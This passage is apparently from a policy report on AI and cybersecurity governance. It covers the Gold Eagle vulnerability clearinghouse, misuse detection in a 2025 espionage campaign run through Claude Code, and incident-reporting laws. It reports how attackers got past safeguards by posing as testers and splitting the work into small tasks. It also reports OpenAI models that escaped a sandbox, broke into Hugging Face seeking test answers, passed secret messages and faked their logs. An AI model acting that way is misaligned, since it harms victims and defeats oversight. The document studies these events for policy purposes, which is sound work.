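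Under function-based criteria, an organisation would qualify by the work it does. For a water utility, the criteria might include how many people depend on its systems, whether its staff can repair what the model finds, and whether it can keep the model secure. A small utility could then see which criteria it didn't meet, and a security vendor that was refused access while a rival received it could compare both firms against the same standard. Tech Policy Press points out that drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits all involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or outside experts can eventually review.

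Publishing the criteria would also help impostors. A front company could register as a business, wait a year and hire two certified testers. But the eligibility criteria can be public while the fraud checks stay confidential, much as a threshold for reviewing models could be public while the tests stay secret. Anthropic already publishes such criteria for Red Team Access and keeps the right to refuse applicants who meet them. OpenAI does not reveal the checks behind a failed verification.

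The criteria would still be hard to choose. Anthropic's figure of 100 million people favours large software suppliers, and a rural hospital would never reach it. A standard that let in every hospital would require far more reviewers, or quicker and shallower checks. Liu's proposal also concerns early access under the order, so it would not bind the companies' own programmes. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification.

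## The Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities

Defenders with strong models now find software flaws faster than programmers can repair them. The US government launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to manage the backlog. This clearinghouse collects, checks and ranks reports of flaws, then passes them to those who can act on them. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the order behind the 30-day model review, called for it.

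### Why AI-found flaws form a queue

When a model reports a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, check whether it is already known, judge how dangerous it is, write a patch and test that the patch breaks nothing else. Every user then has to install it. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, founder Katie Moussouris argues that people still do most of the work of confirming and fixing flaws. She cites Anthropic's public dashboard, which showed patches for only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid reported bugs, or about 6%. Anthropic had not updated the dashboard since 22 May, so the figure may understate later progress.

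Suppose a clearinghouse receives 1,000 reports of real vulnerabilities each week and its analysts can check 400. After ten weeks the backlog is 6,000, and a new report waits 15 weeks. If half the reports are duplicates and software removes them first, 500 a week reach the analysts. The backlog after ten weeks is then 1,000, and a new report waits two and a half weeks.

The programmers who maintain the software are worse off, however. With duplicates removed, the analysts confirm about 400 different flaws a week, up from about 200. If the maintainers can fix only 100 a week, their backlog grows three times as fast. Speeding up the early steps moves the queue to the repair stage, so a clearinghouse also has to choose which flaws maintainers fix first.

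Bad reports make the queue longer. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) found that open-source projects suffered most, and quoted an experienced researcher who no longer wanted to report to programmes that could not tell him from a spammer. This problem may be shrinking. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that by August, users of Mythos and similar models had become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told the publication that the worry about validation was "probably a bit outdated".

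Attackers don't have to wait in this queue and can use AI to write an exploit within minutes of a flaw's discovery. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits.

### The path of a report

Several agencies share responsibility for Gold Eagle. The White House's launch statement (2026) named the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, and CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the Treasury manages it. *Gold Eagle Initiative AI Cyber Clearinghouse*, a flyer from the technology supplier Carahsoft, adds that the order also gave the NSA a role in setting it up and set a 30-day deadline, which the launch missed by 12 days. Companies take part voluntarily, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes.

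Officials have described the procedure only in outline. Some of the steps below come from CISA's ordinary programme for handling vulnerability reports, which Gold Eagle is meant to speed up.

1. Intake: reports arrive through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which is also home to the CERT Coordination Center.
2. Sorting: software removes duplicates, analyses the reports and ranks them for the center's staff.
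3. Confirmation: an analyst checks that the flaw is new, opens a case and puts the finder in touch with the software's maker, who is asked to confirm the claim. A laboratory can test the flaw's impact if necessary, according to slides in Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026).
4. Ranking: CISA gives a flaw an identifying number in the CVE list and a severity score. A team of government and industry engineers then decides which flaws are most urgent.
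5. Distribution: the clearinghouse sends confirmed findings to software makers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.
6. Repair: the maker or maintainer releases a patch, and each user installs it.

It is unclear who may use the first step. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone could submit a flaw through VINCE, but the law firm McDonald Hopkins wrote in *Gold Eagle Initiative* that the system was not open to the public. Both may be right. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that CISA tells people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE. The restricted part is therefore probably the channel for large batches of AI findings. Water companies can apply by email to join Gold Eagle directly, according to WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. WaterISAC,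 the water sector's body for sharing threat information, also takes part and passes what it learns to its members.

The check for novelty depends on good records of known flaws. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that flaws found by AI are overwhelming one such record, the CVE list, and sharply reducing the quality of its data.

Ranking vulnerabilities is harder to centralise. CISA's directive for federal agencies uses four criteria, and Moussouris says at least two of them depend on the organisation. A flaw in a program for viewing X-rays might be an emergency for a hospital and irrelevant to a bank. But the government may know which flaws foreign hackers are preparing to use, and neither the hospital nor the bank can find that out alone. It makes sense for the clearinghouse to estimate how likely an attack is, and for each organisation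 to judge how much damage it would do.

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that, at the launch, a senior official said administrators were still working out how to tell those affected about flaws without leaks. Some recipients will have no patch to install, because the maker has abandoned the product or because an industrial system cannot be stopped for an update. Lorenc thinks the government can be most useful in these cases, by telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. The clearinghouse could also publicise patches that users have written for old versions of open-source software.

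### No figures since the launch

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws. The government has not published the number of reports, confirmed flaws or patches, or the average time for any step, so outsiders cannot tell whether the clearinghouse has shortened the queue.

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts for a programme of Gold Eagle's size, and that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for a human to read them. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who presented Gold Eagle to the press, lost his post in November, and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, became acting director (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

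Gold Eagle operates alongside similar programmes: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. One of its tasks is "deconfliction", which means stopping several teams from scanning the same code, but it can only do this among its own participants. Other researchers will continue to scan what they like and report their findings directly to the maintainers. Moussouris considers it more realistic to coordinate the scans that government agencies run themselves.

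Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding firm Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in. If it does, he would rather it rebuild CISA, which Congress assigned this task and the administration has cut back heavily. Moussouris adds that researchers and software makers have trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and have no such relationship with the Treasury. The Treasury's role makes some sense because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but volunteers who maintain software libraries in their spare time have different needs from banks.

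### A law that keeps almost expiring

A company that tells the government about a flaw in its systems may also be giving evidence to a regulator or a customer's lawyer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk by protecting companies that share threat information against private lawsuits, antitrust claims, some regulatory penalties and requests under freedom-of-information law. A senior official said at Gold Eagle's launch that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act.

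Congress wrote the act to last ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods. The earlier dates below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), and the date of the latest extension comes from Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

| Period | Status of the 2015 act |
|---|---|
| 30 September to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
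| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force, temporary renewal |
| Several days after 30 January 2026 | Lapsed |
| February to 30 September 2026 | In force, temporary renewal |
| 30 September to 11 December 2026 | In force, stopgap funding bill |

The act therefore survived the September deadline, and Gold Eagle has had the act's protection since the launch. That protection ends on 11 December unless Congress acts again. The administration wants a ten-year renewal. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked for an extension through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing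 law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

The damage a lapse would do is uncertain. When the act expired in 2025, Engadget's *Congress let a key cybersecurity law expire this week* quoted Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable, who predicted "many more lawyers" and slower sharing, especially under new agreements. His forecast is plausible, but he is a lawyer who favours renewal. Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security firm BreachLock, told Security Magazine that the repeated uncertainty changes what companies are willing to share even before the law expires. This uncertainty may matter more for Gold Eagle than a lapse of a few days, because companies have to decide whether to build their reporting procedures around a protection that could expire by Christmas.

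Even with the act in force, its protection has gaps. Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether their Gold Eagle activities qualify for it. A cybersecurity lawyer quoted by Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, warned that reporting flaws could still expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury's role adds to this risk because one of its bureaus supervises national banks. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal immigration agency, wants the law to give more protection to companies that report voluntarily. A clearinghouse most needs reports of flaws that have no fix yet, but Barney says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies may be particularly hesitant to report these.

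### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October, three months after the launch, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws using OpenAI and Google models and reported them, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would be faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This crude defence also shut out ordinary readers, but site owners could use it without waiting for anyone else. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain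 elusive* (2026) noted that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

The attacks on the decoys show that working exploits were in circulation within five days of the fix. The lack of mass exploitation is harder to interpret. Site owners may have patched quickly, or attackers may have saved their exploits for a few valuable targets whose owners had not yet noticed the attacks.

Gold Eagle has no publicly known role in this. PHP is open-source and much of the country depends on it, so it is the kind of software the clearinghouse was built for. The researchers and PHP's maintainers evidently did not need a federal intermediary to find and fix the flaws. The clearinghouse might have helped with the next step by telling a small utility or a county government whether its systems ran PHP, how urgent the update was and what to do in the meantime.

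The leak also shows why warning more people early is risky. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *q* of leaking a secret, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a warning, 100 recipients produce a leak about 10% of the time and 1,000 recipients about 63% of the time. A clearinghouse that warned every water company before a patch existed would therefore probably warn some attackers too. It is better to tell only the people who can write the fix, and to have the wider warning ready to send when the patch is released.

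### A store worth robbing

Gold Eagle has to collect descriptions of software flaws that nobody has fixed. Moussouris asks why a hacker would attack a thousand organisations when they could hit the "bug jackpot" with a single break-in.

The number of flaws an attacker could steal from the clearinghouse depends on how quickly they are patched and removed. On average, it holds the number of flaws that arrive each week multiplied by the number of weeks each one stays. If 400 arrive each week and vendors take ten weeks to patch them, an attacker who breaks in will find about 4,000 usable flaws. Halving the patching time would halve that number. If patching remains slow, a clearinghouse that takes in reports quickly is therefore more dangerous than one that takes in fewer.

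The agencies involved have had security failures. Moussouris mentions that keys to CISA's cloud systems sat in a public code repository for six months. *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau that holds banks' reports of suspicious activity, disclosed unauthorised access to some of its systems. The bureau had not said what the intruders saw. No public evidence connects that breach to Gold Eagle, whose reports are stored on a platform at Carnegie Mellon, but a bank will probably consider the breach when deciding whether to describe its weak points to a Treasury programme.

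Before Gold Eagle, the CERT Coordination Center, large software makers and AI companies already stored some software flaws centrally. The clearinghouse adds risk because of the volume of flaws involved and because it is meant to gather those that matter most to the country.

Another worry is that the government has an interest in leaving some flaws unpatched. An intelligence agency can use an unpatched flaw to enter a foreign network, and loses that access when the maker repairs it. American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh the competing interests and decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it secret. These secrets can leak, as in 2017, when hackers published an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Other criminals built the tool into WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry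 spread, but many organisations had not installed it.

There is no evidence that the NSA has held back a flaw reported to Gold Eagle. But no published rule covers whether it could ask for a delay, which finders may reasonably want to know before submitting. The CERT Coordination Center's general policy offers some protection, because the center normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Finders can protect themselves better by telling the software's maker when they report to Gold Eagle, so that no agency can withhold the flaw from the maker.

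### Did earlier clearinghouses fail?

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in June that the US government was about to repeat a past failure. Its main evidence is Automated Indicator Sharing, a CISA service through which computers exchange signs of attack, such as the internet addresses that hackers use. Participation fell 65% from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024. One private platform supplied 89% of the public collection that year. Many recipients ignored the data because operators don't know what to do with an address that lacks context.

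The group concludes that government clearinghouses don't deliver timely, useful information and that the 2015 act should not be renewed. It also calls the fear of antitrust claims a myth, because American competition authorities have long said that legitimate sharing of security information is lawful. The group would give strong models directly to the people who run and maintain software, as Project Glasswing did, so they can repair their own code.

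Supporters of the act point to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What* credits the act with strengthening the response, in which companies and the FBI contained the hackers at home and shared information with 80 other countries. The FBI has praised that cooperation, but it is less clear that the act made it possible, because companies under attack have their own reasons to call the FBI.

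The figures on Automated Indicator Sharing are damaging, but they support a narrower conclusion than the group draws. Participation collapsed while the act was fully in force, so legal protection was evidently not enough to make companies share, though it may still be necessary. Gold Eagle also handles a different kind of information. A list of suspicious addresses goes stale quickly and leaves the recipient to work out a response, whereas the obvious response to a confirmed flaw in a named program is to install the patch or switch off the affected part.

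Under Glasswing, repairs went much faster at large partners such as Mozilla than in open-source projects, so it is not a clean counterexample either. Giving volunteer maintainers a stronger model helps only if they have time to use it. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, expects Gold Eagle to be most valuable for small operators such as local governments, which cannot search for flaws themselves.

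Companies stopped taking part in the older service when they got little back, and they would presumably do the same with Gold Eagle. At the launch, Moussouris urged the government to record how many flaws people fix, how long patches take and how often the same bugs return, before and after the clearinghouse began work. The government has not published any such baseline.

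## Detecting misuse and reporting it to governments

Anyone with a copy of a program can look for flaws in it, so a clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle can draw on many finders. But the clearest traces of an AI model's misuse are in the developer's own logs, so a government often learns of it only if the developer notices and reports it. The best-known case is a 2025 hacking campaign that a group ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It shows how a company can detect misuse and is a useful test of the laws that now require companies to report serious incidents.

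### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

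Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, which took perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimated at 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators claimed to work for a security firm testing defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude mistakenly reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

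Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its account on 13 November, about two months after detection. It has not said which authorities it told, or on which day.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The report names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as network addresses that other organisations could look for in their own logs. Anthropic expresses "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the group but does not publish its reasons. Security researchers quoted by Ars Technica that week doubted that the attackers had got the model to do so much work on its own, when it often frustrated its ordinary users.

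The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds, and only someone with the logs could have determined the right number. Anthropic had not caught the error during two months of preparation.

The core of the account is probably sound, because Anthropic was describing the abuse of its own product and the victims and authorities it had contacted could have contradicted it. The 80 to 90% figure is less reliable, because it is Anthropic's own estimate and nobody else can repeat the calculation. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stress how capable the model was, since its report recommends AI for defence.

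### From a flagged request to a banned account

Companies usually start with classifiers that examine individual requests and answers. These work poorly against an attacker who splits the job into steps, because steps such as scanning a network or testing a password are also routine work for security professionals. Anthropic says that the false story kept the group hidden for long enough to launch its campaign, and that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Earlier that November, Google had reported that a China-linked user got help from its Gemini model under a similar pretext, by posing as a competitor in a hacking contest.

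A long series of requests can give an attacker away even if no single request does. Suppose that attackers send a certain kind of task *L* times as often as honest users do. If each task is independent evidence, then

odds that the account is malicious after *n* tasks = starting odds × *L*^*n*.

If one account in 100,000 is malicious and *L* is 1.5, each task is only weak evidence. The chance that an account is malicious is then about 1 in 1,700 after 10 such tasks, 1 in 31 after 20, and 2 in 3 after 30. But if an attacker spreads the 30 tasks evenly over three accounts, the chance for each account is only about 1 in 1,700. Investigators therefore look for signs that several accounts are linked, such as shared payment details or nearly identical prompts.

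Treating each suspicious task as independent evidence of misuse is optimistic, because an honest penetration tester also sends many such tasks in a row, and the thirtieth adds little evidence beyond the first. To tell a tester from an attacker, an investigator needs outside evidence, above all whether the target's owner has agreed to the test.

Human investigators take over once the automated checks have removed most of the false alarms. They must establish what the account holder did, which other accounts were involved and whom to warn. Anthropic's threat intelligence team used Claude extensively to analyse the data from this campaign. The work still took ten days, and an attack can be over much sooner. In the report's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. The human operators spent at most half an hour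 reviewing the results of both stages.

Anthropic has not said when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long it went unnoticed. Some intrusions succeeded before the bans, and detection helped those victims mainly by letting them limit the damage and close the way in. The company has since improved its cyber classifiers and, when it published the report, was prototyping systems that would give earlier warning.

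### The privacy cost of keeping logs

The attackers worked across sessions that spanned several days. A company that deleted every conversation immediately could not have connected the sessions or reconstructed the attack afterwards. Under its consumer policy in late 2025, Anthropic could keep conversations for up to two years if its classifiers flagged them, and could keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. It normally removed conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them.

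Classifiers make mistakes, so the retained material includes harmless conversations, some of them about a user's health or an employer's unpublished code. Staff may read these conversations, thieves may steal them and courts may demand them. In May 2025 a US judge hearing the New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order, which stayed in effect until September, covered users who had done nothing to attract suspicion.

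A company can reduce the exposure of private conversations by analysing them in groups. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system in which a model summarises conversations, leaves out personal details and groups similar ones, so that analysts look at the groups first. The company used it to find a network of accounts producing spam, although no single conversation had broken its rules. This method detects large, repetitive abuse better than it detects a careful spy whose requests resemble nobody else's. It is harder to use with business customers whose contracts forbid keeping their conversations, because there may be nothing to group.

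Each company also sees only its own service. If GTG-1002 had moved to another developer's model after the bans, Anthropic could no longer have monitored it. An attacker who runs an open model on rented computers leaves no logs with the developer. Threat reports partly make up for this by telling other companies what to look for. An index of threat research lists one numbered group under Anthropic's 2025 report on the espionage campaign and 37 under *Countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The rise may reflect better detection or broader coverage as well as more misuse.

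### What the laws require

Until recently, a company that found such a campaign could decide whether to tell a government. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted reporting duties, though New York's has not taken effect yet. The EU's rules are in its AI Act. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among others, explains how companies can comply and sets the deadlines.

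| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
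| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What counts | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition | A "serious incident" |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

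California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The definition is close to the one in the FRONTIER Act, with the same $1 billion damage threshold and the same condition that a cyberattack by the model had no meaningful human oversight.
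3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to bring out does not count.

If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report can be very short, because the state's form need only cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

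New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, copies these definitions and the 24-hour rule. Its main difference is a shorter normal deadline. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can also write rules requiring more information after an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a third state law, described in American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), that uses the same definition of an incident.

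The European definition is broader. It counts an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code gives companies two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for the remaining harms. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

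### Would the campaign have been reportable?

Neither American law was in force in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, when Anthropic's ten-day investigation had probably just ended. But the laws' definitions can still be applied to the facts.

The attack is almost certainly not a reportable incident under SB 53. The attackers used Claude without stealing its weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident. The fourth doesn't fit either, because there is no sign that Claude deceived Anthropic, although the attackers did deceive Claude.

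The second kind comes closest. The campaign was a cyberattack, and the law counts intangible property, so stolen data might qualify as a loss. But no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The law also requires that the model acted without meaningful human oversight, but the group's operators approved the move to active exploitation and the final theft of data. The attackers' control therefore makes the incident less likely to be reportable, even though it didn't reduce the harm to the victims.

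New York's law gives the same answer, since its definition is the same.

The European rules most likely required a report. Stealing personal data may breach laws protecting fundamental rights, and the code expressly mentions cyberattacks in connection with its five-day deadline. It is less clear whether this covers attacks that use the model against other people's systems, or only attacks on the developer. Anthropic has also not said whether any victim was in the EU. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance, so the duty might depend on which version of Claude the group used.

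The deadlines below assume that Anthropic first noticed the activity on 15 September. A company might argue that it only understood the activity at the end of its investigation, so the last column counts from 25 September.

| Law | Was a report due? | Deadline counted from 15 September | Deadline counted from 25 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | 30 September | 10 October |
| RAISE Act | No | 18 September | 28 September |
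| EU code, cybersecurity breach | Arguably | 20 September | 30 September |
| EU code, other serious harm | Arguably | 30 September | 10 October |

The choice of starting point shifts every deadline by ten days, more than the difference between New York's deadline and the EU's five days. New York handles this best because its clock starts once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief. California counts from "discovering" the incident, but its law does not say how certain the company has to be.

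All of these dates fall at least a month before Anthropic told the public about the campaign. The comparison somewhat overstates the laws' benefit, since the company was already working with authorities in September. A legal duty would mainly have guaranteed that a specific office learned of the campaign by a set date, whether or not the company wanted to cooperate.

### The Hugging Face break-in

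The intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the Californian definition. The models had escaped from a closed test environment and were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the breach itself took only hours.

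Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report any of this to a state. Without deaths, injuries or huge losses, only the fourth kind of incident could apply, and each of its conditions was open to dispute. Outsiders did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide their actions, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that a break-in with limited damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

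California reached the same conclusion. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later explained that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair point about ordinary break-ins, which other laws already cover, but it is less convincing for a model that attacked another company without instructions.

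In late August, after Snow's statement, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. According to Mission Local's summary, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages, about 700 joined the attack, and the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs look much more like deception of the developer than anything known in July. The condition about catastrophic risk would still be in dispute, but the state based its answer on incomplete information.

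Arnold and Llerena think the main flaw in the current laws is that a company has to report only if it can already establish deception or increased risk. Often nobody can establish either without the details that a report should supply. They would instead require a report when the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures could all be reportable, even if nobody had been harmed.

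OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53. In November the Governor of California announced recommendations that include broader incident reporting, but these would need new legislation (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

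### Warning of a capability before anyone uses it

The state laws mostly apply after harm has occurred. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a system that starts earlier. It adapts the process researchers use for reporting software flaws to the reporting of dangerous model capabilities.

The developer, an outside researcher or a government tester would report such an ability to a government coordinator. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary. The coordinator would pass the important ones to the people responsible for the threatened systems, so that they had as much time as possible to prepare. Before the espionage campaign, Anthropic's evaluations had shown that cyber capabilities were doubling every six months. In June 2025 it had identified a criminal who used Claude in break-ins while closely directing its work. A coordinator with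 both pieces of evidence could have warned likely targets that summer that attacks would become more automated.

Such a warning might not have helped a chemical company much, since it wouldn't have included the attacker's identity or the weakness. It would have been more useful to other AI developers, which could have looked for the same behaviour on their own services. Capability reports work best when the recipient can take a specific action in response, as in the Federation of American Scientists' example, where operators of old systems get early access to the model to repair those systems.

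Another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would put warnings and actual harms into one system. It uses definitions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which distinguishes "AI incidents" from "AI hazards", or situations likely to cause harm. Recording both would help officials learn what kinds of event occur and develop better categories, but it would also duplicate some of the voluntary reporting that senators have proposed for databases of software flaws.

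### The national-security incident regime

Ortega's 2025 proposal, described earlier, links the reporting duty to the claims in the developer's "national security case". After the company gives its 24-hour notice, a government agency would help it change its security and safety procedures. Ortega modelled the scheme on the incident rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous pathogen research, fields where one failure can threaten national security.

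Whether this regime would have covered the espionage campaign depends on exactly what Anthropic had claimed. If it had claimed only that Claude could not turn an untrained person into a hacker, the campaign would not have contradicted the claim, because the attackers were well-resourced professionals. If it had claimed that the safeguards would stop Claude from breaking into real companies, the campaign would have disproved the claim on the first day, and a report would have been due on 16 September, long before anybody knew the extent of the damage.

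This approach avoids a fixed list of harms, which lawmakers could never keep complete. Its weakness is that the company writes the claims and benefits from keeping them modest. The government would have to examine the case before release and insist on claims that matter, which takes expertise and time that a voluntary 30-day review may not provide. The agency's role in the repair is also the most valuable addition to current laws, which give the state only a short description of the incident.

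### The AI Incident Reporting Act

H.R. 9477, a bill in Congress, combines elements of both proposals. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) recorded its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Moran hoped a separate bill would win bipartisan support more easily than the broader AI legislation under discussion, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has its own reporting duty, with a 72-hour deadline.

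Under U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the law covers. A developer would have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that any of the following has occurred:

- A model attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or resist shutdown.
- Someone steals the weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model tries to copy them out itself.
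- A model shows abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- A model, without being prompted, shows that it can materially speed up or automate AI research, with serious implications for security.
- One of these events would probably have occurred, and only luck or an outsider's actions prevented it.

The last item includes near misses, which the state laws do not cover. The bill also provides for faster reports when serious harm is imminent or continuing, and for fines of up to $2 million per day of violation.

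If the department had designated the model, the espionage campaign would probably have been reportable by 22 September 2025. It would have qualified because of the ability it demonstrated, since the bill doesn't list misuse by customers as a separate category. If a second group had used the same ability against other victims in October, Anthropic could have argued that it had already reported the ability and didn't have to report the second campaign. The department could close this gap by rule, because the bill allows it to add kinds of incident.

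The capability category also overlaps with the bill's criteria for covered models. When the department sets its thresholds, it must give particular weight to whether a model can engage in reportable activity, so many covered models would be reportable as soon as their developers tested them. Filing one report per model and ability is a small burden, and close to what O'Brien and colleagues wanted. But officials would have to separate these predictable reports from reports of an attack in progress.

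### Short deadlines and early mistakes

A deadline of 24 or 72 hours forces a company to report before it understands what happened. Anthropic still had the speed of the attack badly wrong after two months, so a report on the third day would very likely have contained worse errors. An official who acted on it might have warned the wrong organisations or overestimated the attackers.

Late information also does harm, especially to victims. The model in the espionage campaign could extract a database within hours. Even a 24-hour reporting rule would not have prevented such a theft, but it could have helped the next target. The most important facts at this stage are simple, such as which organisations are under attack and whether the attacker still has access. A company can usually supply these long before it can explain who was responsible or how much of the work the model did.

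Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice when a full report would interfere with the response, with details to follow once the event is over or officials ask for them. They would reserve the fastest deadlines for the few cases that need police or emergency services. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer amend its first report but don't require it to. Moran's bill would require supplements as important new information comes in, and the EU code expects updates and a final report. Compulsory updates seem clearly better, because an error in an early report does little harm if the company has to correct it.

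### Confidentiality and the fear of punishment

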